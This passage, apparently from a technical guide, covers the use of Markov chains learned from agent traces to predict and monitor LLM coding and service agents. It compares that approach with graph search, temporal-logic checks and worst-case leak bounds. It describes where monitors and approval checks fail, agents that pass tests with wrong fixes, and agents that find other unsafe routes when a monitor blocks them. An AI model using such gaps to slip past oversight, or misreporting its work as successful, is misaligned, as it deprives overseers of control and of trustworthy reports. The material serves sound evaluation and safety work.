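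| Agent's model | Starting from the original code | Starting from the failed work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

In the four-state chain, every successful run passes through B, so the probability of success from B can't be lower than from A. But here the agents did far worse when somebody had already edited the code. Separate chains for each task wouldn't fix this mismatch, because the tasks are the same in both columns. Adding a predicate for the share of tests passed would make it worse, because the median starting state already passed 98.4 per cent of the hidden tests.

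These figures show how much two situations in one abstract state can differ, but they don't describe an average visit to B, because Li and colleagues selected only work they knew was wrong. The figures also matter for any team that lets one agent continue another's work, because a log of agents that all started from the original code contains no runs that started from another agent's work.

### Situations missing from the log

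The four-state chain allows only six moves out of A and B, and the log contains each of them at least ten times. With so few states, almost any new behaviour would look like a move already in the log. If the agent deleted half the repository after its first edit, the run would stay in B. To estimate how much behaviour is missing from the log, an analyst needs a more detailed record, such as one that includes the tool, the type of result and several more predicates.

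Suppose that the log contains 300 transitions between these finer states, and that six of them are the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, uses such single examples to estimate the chance that the next transition will be of a kind that has never occurred:

$$\hat P_{\text{new}}=\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{6}{300}=0.02$$

Here $N$ is the number of transitions and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. This works because a transition removed at random from the log can stand in for the next one to arrive. There is a 2 per cent chance that the removed transition is one of the six whose kind occurred only once, in which case the other 299 include none of the same kind.

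Even if the model covers 98 per cent of steps, about a third of 20-step runs will include at least one transition missing from the model, because the chance of a run containing nothing new is $0.98^{20}$, or 67 per cent.

This calculation treats steps as independent, which can make the estimate too low. If one run repeats a strange command five times, the calculation doesn't count that transition as one seen only once, even though it occurred in only one run. A safer method is to count the kinds of transition that occurred in exactly one run and divide by the number of runs. This estimates how many new kinds the next run will contain.

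New situations can keep appearing for a long time. In the SWE-agent data, Cho and colleagues found that the main cycle of searching, editing and running code was already present after 80 runs, but rare commands went on appearing until about 1,200. They also proved a bound on how many runs are needed to observe every transition at least once. If there are $r$ kinds of transition and each appears in a run with probability at least $p$, then

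$$N\ge\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs are enough, with confidence $1-\delta$. For the 51 transitions in the SWE-agent model, they assume $p=0.01$ and get 693 runs at 95 per cent confidence. The commands that first appeared around run 1,200 suggest that some transitions are rarer than that. For one that occurs in a thousandth of runs, the bound rises to about 6,900.

Their software also deletes any transition it has observed exactly once, unless it is the only way out of a state. This removes accidental detours from the model, but also the counts that the Good–Turing estimate needs. An analyst should calculate the estimate before cleaning the log.

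When a run may reach a state that nobody has listed, an explicit "unknown" state works better than Laplace smoothing, which can't add the missing state or estimate the chance of success from it. If a run enters the unknown state, the monitor reports that it has no estimate. For forecasts, the analyst can calculate the success rate twice, counting every unknown run first as a failure and then as a success. If a third of runs enter the unknown state and 90 per cent of the others succeed, the overall success rate lies between 60 and 93 per cent.

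### A changed agent

A chain describes the agent that produced the log. If the team changes the language model, the prompt, the tools or the amount of reasoning, some of the probabilities are likely to change. An agent that saves notes for later runs can change without anyone releasing a new version.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, show how large these changes can be. They classified the actions in 143,209 coding runs from 125 combinations of model, settings and scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions. Some of their comparisons on a shared set of 110 tasks are:

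| Change | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning effort from medium to extra high | Actions per run | 24.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 replaced by GPT-5.6 Sol | Actions per run | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning effort from low to extra high | Runs that review the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 moved from a generic scaffold to Claude Code | Edits made with the scaffold's own editing tool | 37.0% | 92.4% |

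The old chain may no longer hold after an update, even if the success rate stays the same, because agents with similar success rates can behave differently. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold but different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They used six measures, including the number of actions, the number of test runs and the share of actions spent exploring. In 58 of the 60 pairs, the agents differed clearly on at least three measures. When they divided one agent's runs into two random halves, the halves differed this much only 0.8 per cent of the time.

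Their classification agreed with a panel of six language models on only 82 per cent of actions in a test sample. But the random halves went through the same software, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference. A fitted Markov chain reproduces the average number of actions in the runs it was fitted to, so two agents with different averages can't share the same chain.

The single state machine accepted the runs of four different models, but Cho and colleagues had built it from those same runs. A harder test is to build the machine from one model's runs and try it on another's. Machines built this way could follow between 96 and 99 per cent of the other model's steps, depending on the customer-service domain, compared with practically 100 per cent for the original model. So most moves are common to all four models.

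But the same moves can have very different probabilities. Suppose that an update to the code-fixing agent leaves its behaviour in A unchanged but alters the probabilities in B:

| Version | Stay in B | Success | Failure | Success from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| New | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The same six moves are possible in both versions, so one state machine accepts every run of either agent, even though the success rate has halved. Cho and colleagues note that the four models differ in their transition probabilities. A list of possible moves may therefore still apply when the model changes, but the probabilities have to be estimated again.

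Adding new runs to the old counts updates the chain slowly. After 25 runs of the new version, a chain fitted to all 125 runs would give a success probability of about 0.60 from B, when the true figure is 0.33. The analyst could use only the most recent runs, but having fewer runs makes the estimates noisier. It's better to record the version of the model, prompt, tools and settings in every trace and start new counts when any of them changes. About 40 runs of the new version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 0.20 to 0.10 in the chance of success at each call from B, but a smaller change would need many more.

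### Warnings that change the run

When a monitor such as ProbGuard adds a warning to the prompt, the language model receives an input that was not in the logged runs, so the probabilities learned from those runs may no longer apply after that. The chain can therefore estimate the chance of failure without a warning, but not whether a warning would lower it.

To test how much this matters, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict whether a run would fail. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94, much better than any of the Markov models tested on coding agents. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either added a warning or undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and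 ALFWorld, a simulated household. These results use the predictor's raw probabilities; adjusting them made little difference on HotPotQA.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No intervention | Warning | Undoing the last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 | 38.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
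| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 16.6 |

The same predictor nearly halved MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA but hardly affected GLM's. Even a perfect predictor would have added only four to eight percentage points, according to Vasudev and colleagues, so better predictions alone wouldn't fix this.

They explain the results with a simple balance. Let $p$ be the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the proportion of failing tasks that intervention rescues, and $d$ the proportion of successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

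$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$. An intervention that spoils successes as often as it rescues failures helps only when the agent fails more than half the time.

In the earlier example with easy and hard bugs, a bad model can make a monitor withhold useful warnings. Suppose that a warning in B rescues 25 per cent of runs that would fail and spoils 20 per cent of those that would succeed. Warnings then help only if the chance of failure is above 0.2/0.45, or 44 per cent. Warning all 90 runs as they entered B would rescue 7.5 of the 30 failures but spoil 12 of the 60 successes. If the monitor could identify the 40 hard runs and warn only those, it would still rescue 7.5 but spoil only 2. After three calls in B, the true chance of failure is 57 per cent, so a warning would be worthwhile. But the pooled chain still gives 33 per cent, so a monitor that used it with the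 correct limit of 44 per cent would never issue a warning.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 tasks, with and without intervention, before using a monitor. In their trial with Qwen on ALFWorld, the agent failed 89 per cent of the time without intervention. Intervention turned 12 per cent of the failures into successes and 56 per cent of the successes into failures. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 82 per cent of the time without it, so they correctly predicted a small gain on the full set of 202 tasks.

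Fifty tasks are enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but the individual rates are rough estimates. With a success rate of 11 per cent, only about five of the 50 tasks succeed in each round, so the figure for spoiled successes depends on few tasks. Chance also affects both rates, because the same agent run twice without a monitor would fail some tasks the first time and succeed the second, and do the reverse on others. A second set of unmonitored runs would show how many "rescued" and "spoiled" tasks to expect from chance alone.

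Once a monitor is in use, the logs mix runs with and without warnings. The analyst can separate them with a predicate for whether the agent has received a warning. The monitor should also withhold some warnings at random. Otherwise the logs contain no comparable runs without warnings, and the analyst can't tell whether the warnings still help after the next update.

### Tests that pass on a bad fix

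If one in ten of the code-fixing agent's passing fixes is wrong, its true success rate is 54 per cent, not 60. More runs would not correct the error, and the tests of fit can't detect it, because the log records those runs as successes.

Wrong fixes that pass tests are common enough to matter. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' patches for the 12 small bugs that none of the 19 agents could fix. These patches passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's. One bug made the plotting library Matplotlib double a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it. The agent edited four files to stop the doubling on screen, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure.

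A more detailed predicate, such as "the agent has edited the file that contains the bug", might not help either. The best agents found the right file for all 12 bugs and edited it for ten of them, so this predicate would be true in most of these failed runs.

Li and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an unfinished encryption feature, looked through the changes and ran the package's tests, which all passed. It submitted the work after 43 steps without changing a file, and 11 hidden tests failed. When the same agent started from the original code, it passed all 11.

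Even hidden tests can miss mistakes. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, examined 1,136 runs that passed the benchmark's tests and classified 122 of them, or 10.7 per cent, as "lucky passes". The share varied from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. To identify them, they combined other successful runs on the same task into a reference and scored each run on how closely it followed that reference and how orderly its work was. They then divided the lucky passes into five groups:

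| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Short run without any checking | 19 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 |

The 10.7 per cent can include correct fixes, because a run can reach one by a messy route. Sahoo and colleagues describe 15 of the lucky passes as valid alternatives. The 41 incomplete fixes, 3.6 per cent of all passing runs, matter most for the Markov model. But software assigned the runs to these groups using signs such as low overlap with the reference, which doesn't prove that a fix is incomplete. The total also depends on where Sahoo and colleagues set the limit for a lucky pass.

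To estimate reliability, the team needs to check the fixes directly. It could run tests the agent can't see, or ask engineers to review a random sample of the fixes recorded as successes. Suppose the engineers review 30 of the 60 and find three wrong. The estimated share of wrong fixes is then 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 27 per cent, and the success rate for these 100 runs falls from 60 per cent to between 44 and 59 per cent.

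The team can use the reviewed outcomes to redefine Success and Failure, but a monitor can't use those outcomes as predicates because they become available only after the run. While the agent is working, "the tests passed" should remain an ordinary state with some chance of leading to Failure. The team can estimate that chance from the reviewed runs, but needs to check the estimate again whenever the agent changes, since a new version may pass more tests without producing more correct fixes.

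## When another method answers the question better

Using a learned Markov chain requires a list of predicates, a large log and several tests of fit. Other methods can answer many questions about an agent with less work, and some questions with a stronger guarantee.

| Question | Method | What it needs | What the answer guarantees | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent succeed? | Count runs | Independent runs with checked outcomes | A confidence interval | Same agent and same mix of tasks only |
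| Can the workflow ever reach a dangerous tool without approval? | Search the workflow graph | Steps fixed in advance | Covers every path in the graph | No probabilities |
| Did this run follow the procedure? | Check the trace against rules | A trace and written rules | A definite answer for that run | Nothing about other runs |
| How safe are a language model's choices in a known environment? | Ask for an action in every state, then use Storm | An MDP, and fixed answers without memory | The exact probability for that MDP | Few real environments have an MDP |
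| How likely is a leak if the detectors make errors? | Compute the worst case over all correlations | An error rate for each detector | An upper limit | The limit can rise to 1 in long runs |
| What are the chances from here, with a larger budget, or after a change? | Learn a Markov chain | Many traces and good predicates | An estimate, if the chain fits | Changes in the agent or its tasks |

A team that only wants the overall success rate can count successes in the log, because a fitted chain would return the same proportion. If failures are rare, the team can report a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5 per cent chance of seeing so few failures. With two failures in 100 runs, the bound is 6.2 per cent.

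### Searching the workflow graph

Some developers fix an agent's possible steps in advance as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each permitted move. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) check such graphs without running the agent. Their software reads the graph directly from four common agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK.

Suppose a refund workflow sends large refunds to a human approver but small ones straight to the tool `issue_refund`. Agentproof checks whether the agent can pay a refund without approval by deleting every human step and searching from the start. The search still reaches `issue_refund` through the branch for small refunds, so Agentproof reports that path. If every refund in the log was large, a Markov chain fitted to plain counts would give the same path a probability of zero.

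Xavier and colleagues tried this on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and gave typical faults. Five had structural defects, such as a step that drafted an email but wasn't connected to the step that sent it. Ten had no human step. The software also found a missing review that didn't appear in ten random runs of the same workflow. It checked the structure of an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second. Because the faults were added on purpose, the results don't measure how common they are in practice.

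If the extracted graph is correct and the search finds no path, no run can take one. For LangGraph, the software recognises human steps by looking for "human" in the name, so a step called `humanize_reply` could count as an approver. The search also checks only that a path goes through a person, not that the person agreed, so a workflow that issued the refund after a rejection would pass.

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps. It combines the graph with an automaton, much as ProbGuard does, but without probabilities. These rules must be written carefully. One example in the paper, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, is meant to require approval for deployments. But it requires approval after the deployment instead of before it, and its automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before any approval, so a single unapproved deployment would pass. Deleting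 the human steps is the better check here.

A graph search can raise false alarms because it includes paths that the workflow's conditions rule out. It also helps little with an agent that can call any tool at any time, like the code-fixing agent, since every tool is then reachable. Dantas and colleagues note that most deployed agents plan as they go, whereas static checks need a finite graph specified in advance. For such an agent, the team can put the approval step in the code that runs the dangerous tool.

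### Checking a run against written rules

To find out whether a particular run followed a procedure, an analyst can check its trace directly. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use a temporal logic with the operators F, G and U but no probabilities. It also has variables for the arguments and results of tool calls, so a rule can require the agent to close every file it opened. Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the compliance score is

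$$C=1-\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{violated}}w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

One study tested seven language models on 12 kinds of procedure built from artificial arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4 per cent of runs, but its average compliance was only 0.735, mainly because it called tools in the wrong order. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance of 0.874 but got only 43.3 per cent of answers right. A success rate alone would not show this difference in compliance.

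Some violations may be harmless. The rules for each task come from one reference run. Elkoussy and Perez found that models often batched calls that the procedure made one at a time. If two calls don't depend on each other, their order matters only when the procedure requires it.

A monitor can use the same rules to check each call before the agent makes it. But it can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, because the agent could still comply later in the run. Blocking a forbidden call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, raised compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations worked less well and gave three models their lowest scores.

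Agents can follow each rule more often and still fail to complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

A developer has to write the rules, and a plausible rule can fail to check what they intended. Suppose the code-fixing agent must test the final version of its code before committing it. The built-in predicate `Before(run_tests, commit)` compares only the first use of each tool, so an agent that runs the tests, edits the code again and commits without retesting would satisfy it. The developer needs a custom predicate that checks whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit and before the commit, and should try it on a trace that ought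 to fail.

The verdict applies only to the run in the trace. But an analyst who checks every run in a log can report the violation rate with a confidence interval, again without a Markov chain.

### Asking the language model in every state

When the environment is already a known MDP, as in a board game or a simulator with published rules, the analyst can query the language model directly instead of using its logs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* does this with the language model as the policy. COOL-MC describes each reachable state in a prompt and takes the model's answer as the action, and Storm checks the resulting Markov chain.

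The software queries the model only once per state, so the model must give the same output on every visit. If the output varied between left and right, the chain would need the probability of each move. Ollama, the program that ran the models, did not supply these probabilities, so the researchers fixed the random seed instead. The model must also have no memory of earlier moves, because otherwise its output could depend on the route to a state, and there can be infinitely many routes.

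One test was Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares with four holes in the ice. The agent moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

A fifth model, Mistral 7B, had a zero probability of falling in. Its chain had only four states and ten transitions, which is exactly what results if the model always answers "up" from the top row. It would then slide along the edge forever without falling in or reaching the goal. An analyst should therefore check the probability of reaching the goal as well as the probability of harm.

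In a second test, a taxi had to avoid running out of fuel. Three of the five models were certain to run out and two were certain not to. One of the two successful models gave two invalid answers, for which the software has a default action, so its result may depend partly on the software. Every verdict applies to the combination of model, prompt, seed and default action.

These results describe small models from 2025. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* repeats the lake test and adds others with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The models write the weights of a small neural network, which chooses each action in their place. The network always gives the same answer for the same input, and Storm can check it without further calls to the language model. In all 18 runs, the network reached the highest probability of success that any policy could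 achieve, which was 0.822 on the lake.

Storm also found failures that an average would miss. Two of six taxi networks written for two jobs had no chance of completing a third job. Another network chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of states but was certain to break a rule about carrying passengers when low on fuel. The language model fixed this failure in one round of changes after receiving Storm's result.

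The largest of these environments had 16,496 states, and each came with a complete description of its probabilities, which nobody has for a live codebase or a customer.

### Detectors that may make the same mistakes

Suppose two detectors scan every outgoing message for confidential data. The first misses 10 per cent of confidential messages and the second misses 5 per cent. A confidential message leaks only if both miss it.

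| How the errors are related | Confidential messages that both miss |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% |
| They are independent | 0.5% |
| The first detector misses everything the second misses | 5% |

The team knows each error rate but not how the errors are related, so the only safe figure is 5 per cent, ten times the figure for independent errors. In general, for two events with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

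$$P(\text{both})\le\min(p,q),\qquad P(\text{at least one})\le\min(1,\,p+q)$$

The second limit matters when several risks add up. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a detector assigns one message a 0.45 chance of containing company secrets and another a 0.25 chance. A monitor that checks each message against a threshold of 0.5 allows both. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

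Their method applies the same reasoning to a whole run. For instance, an agent redacts a file that has a 0.9 chance of being sensitive, using a tool that fails with probability 0.1, and then adds a second file with a 0.2 chance. The result is sensitive with probability 0.272 if everything is independent, but the probability could be as high as 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30 otherwise. A monitor that blocks at 0.30 would allow the result if it assumed independence and block it if it used the worst case.

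In longer runs, the same file can affect the result in several ways, so the software searches over every pattern of correlation. The exact search doubles in size with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that this can make the limit too high but never too low.

On 197 traces of shell commands and 377 other agent traces, the method blocked every trace whose exact worst-case risk was above the chosen limit. The calculations took an average of 0.22 and 0.30 seconds respectively. On the shell commands, a simulation that assumed independence caught only 60 to 70 per cent of the traces above the limit. Much of that gap arose because the simulation drew each error rate at random from its possible range, not because it assumed independence. When it used the upper end of each range, it caught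 83 to 96 per cent.

These tests used random numbers as error rates and compared the approximation with calculated worst cases, not real leaks. They therefore show that the approximation is accurate, but not how many leaks the method would prevent. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the detectors fail more often. Somebody has to specify what each tool does to sensitive data, which is impractical for an agent that writes its own scripts.

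The worst-case limit also becomes less useful as a run gets longer. If an agent combines ten documents, each with a 0.1 chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 1, compared with 0.65 if the documents are independent. A monitor using the worst case would block the result whatever its threshold. Knowing which errors tend to occur together can lower the limit.

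### Questions for a chain learned from traces

A learned chain is most useful when nobody can supply a complete graph or MDP and the goal is to predict what the agent will do. For example, it can estimate the chance of success from a state that appears in too few logged runs for direct counts to be precise, or with a larger step budget than the log covers.

A chain can also help a team decide which change to test first. In the four-state code-fixing chain, suppose a better search tool would raise the chance of moving from A to B at each call from 0.36 to 0.46, and a clearer test report would raise the chance of success at each call in B from 0.20 to 0.30. In both cases, the agent remains in the same state less often, and its chance of failure at each call doesn't change.

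| Change | Success from B | Success from A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| Better search tool | 0.667 | 0.613 |
| Clearer test report | 0.750 | 0.675 |

The second change adds 7.5 percentage points to the success rate and the first adds only 1.3, although the two changes look equally large. Most runs that leave A already reach B, so a faster search mainly saves calls. The team should therefore try the test report first.
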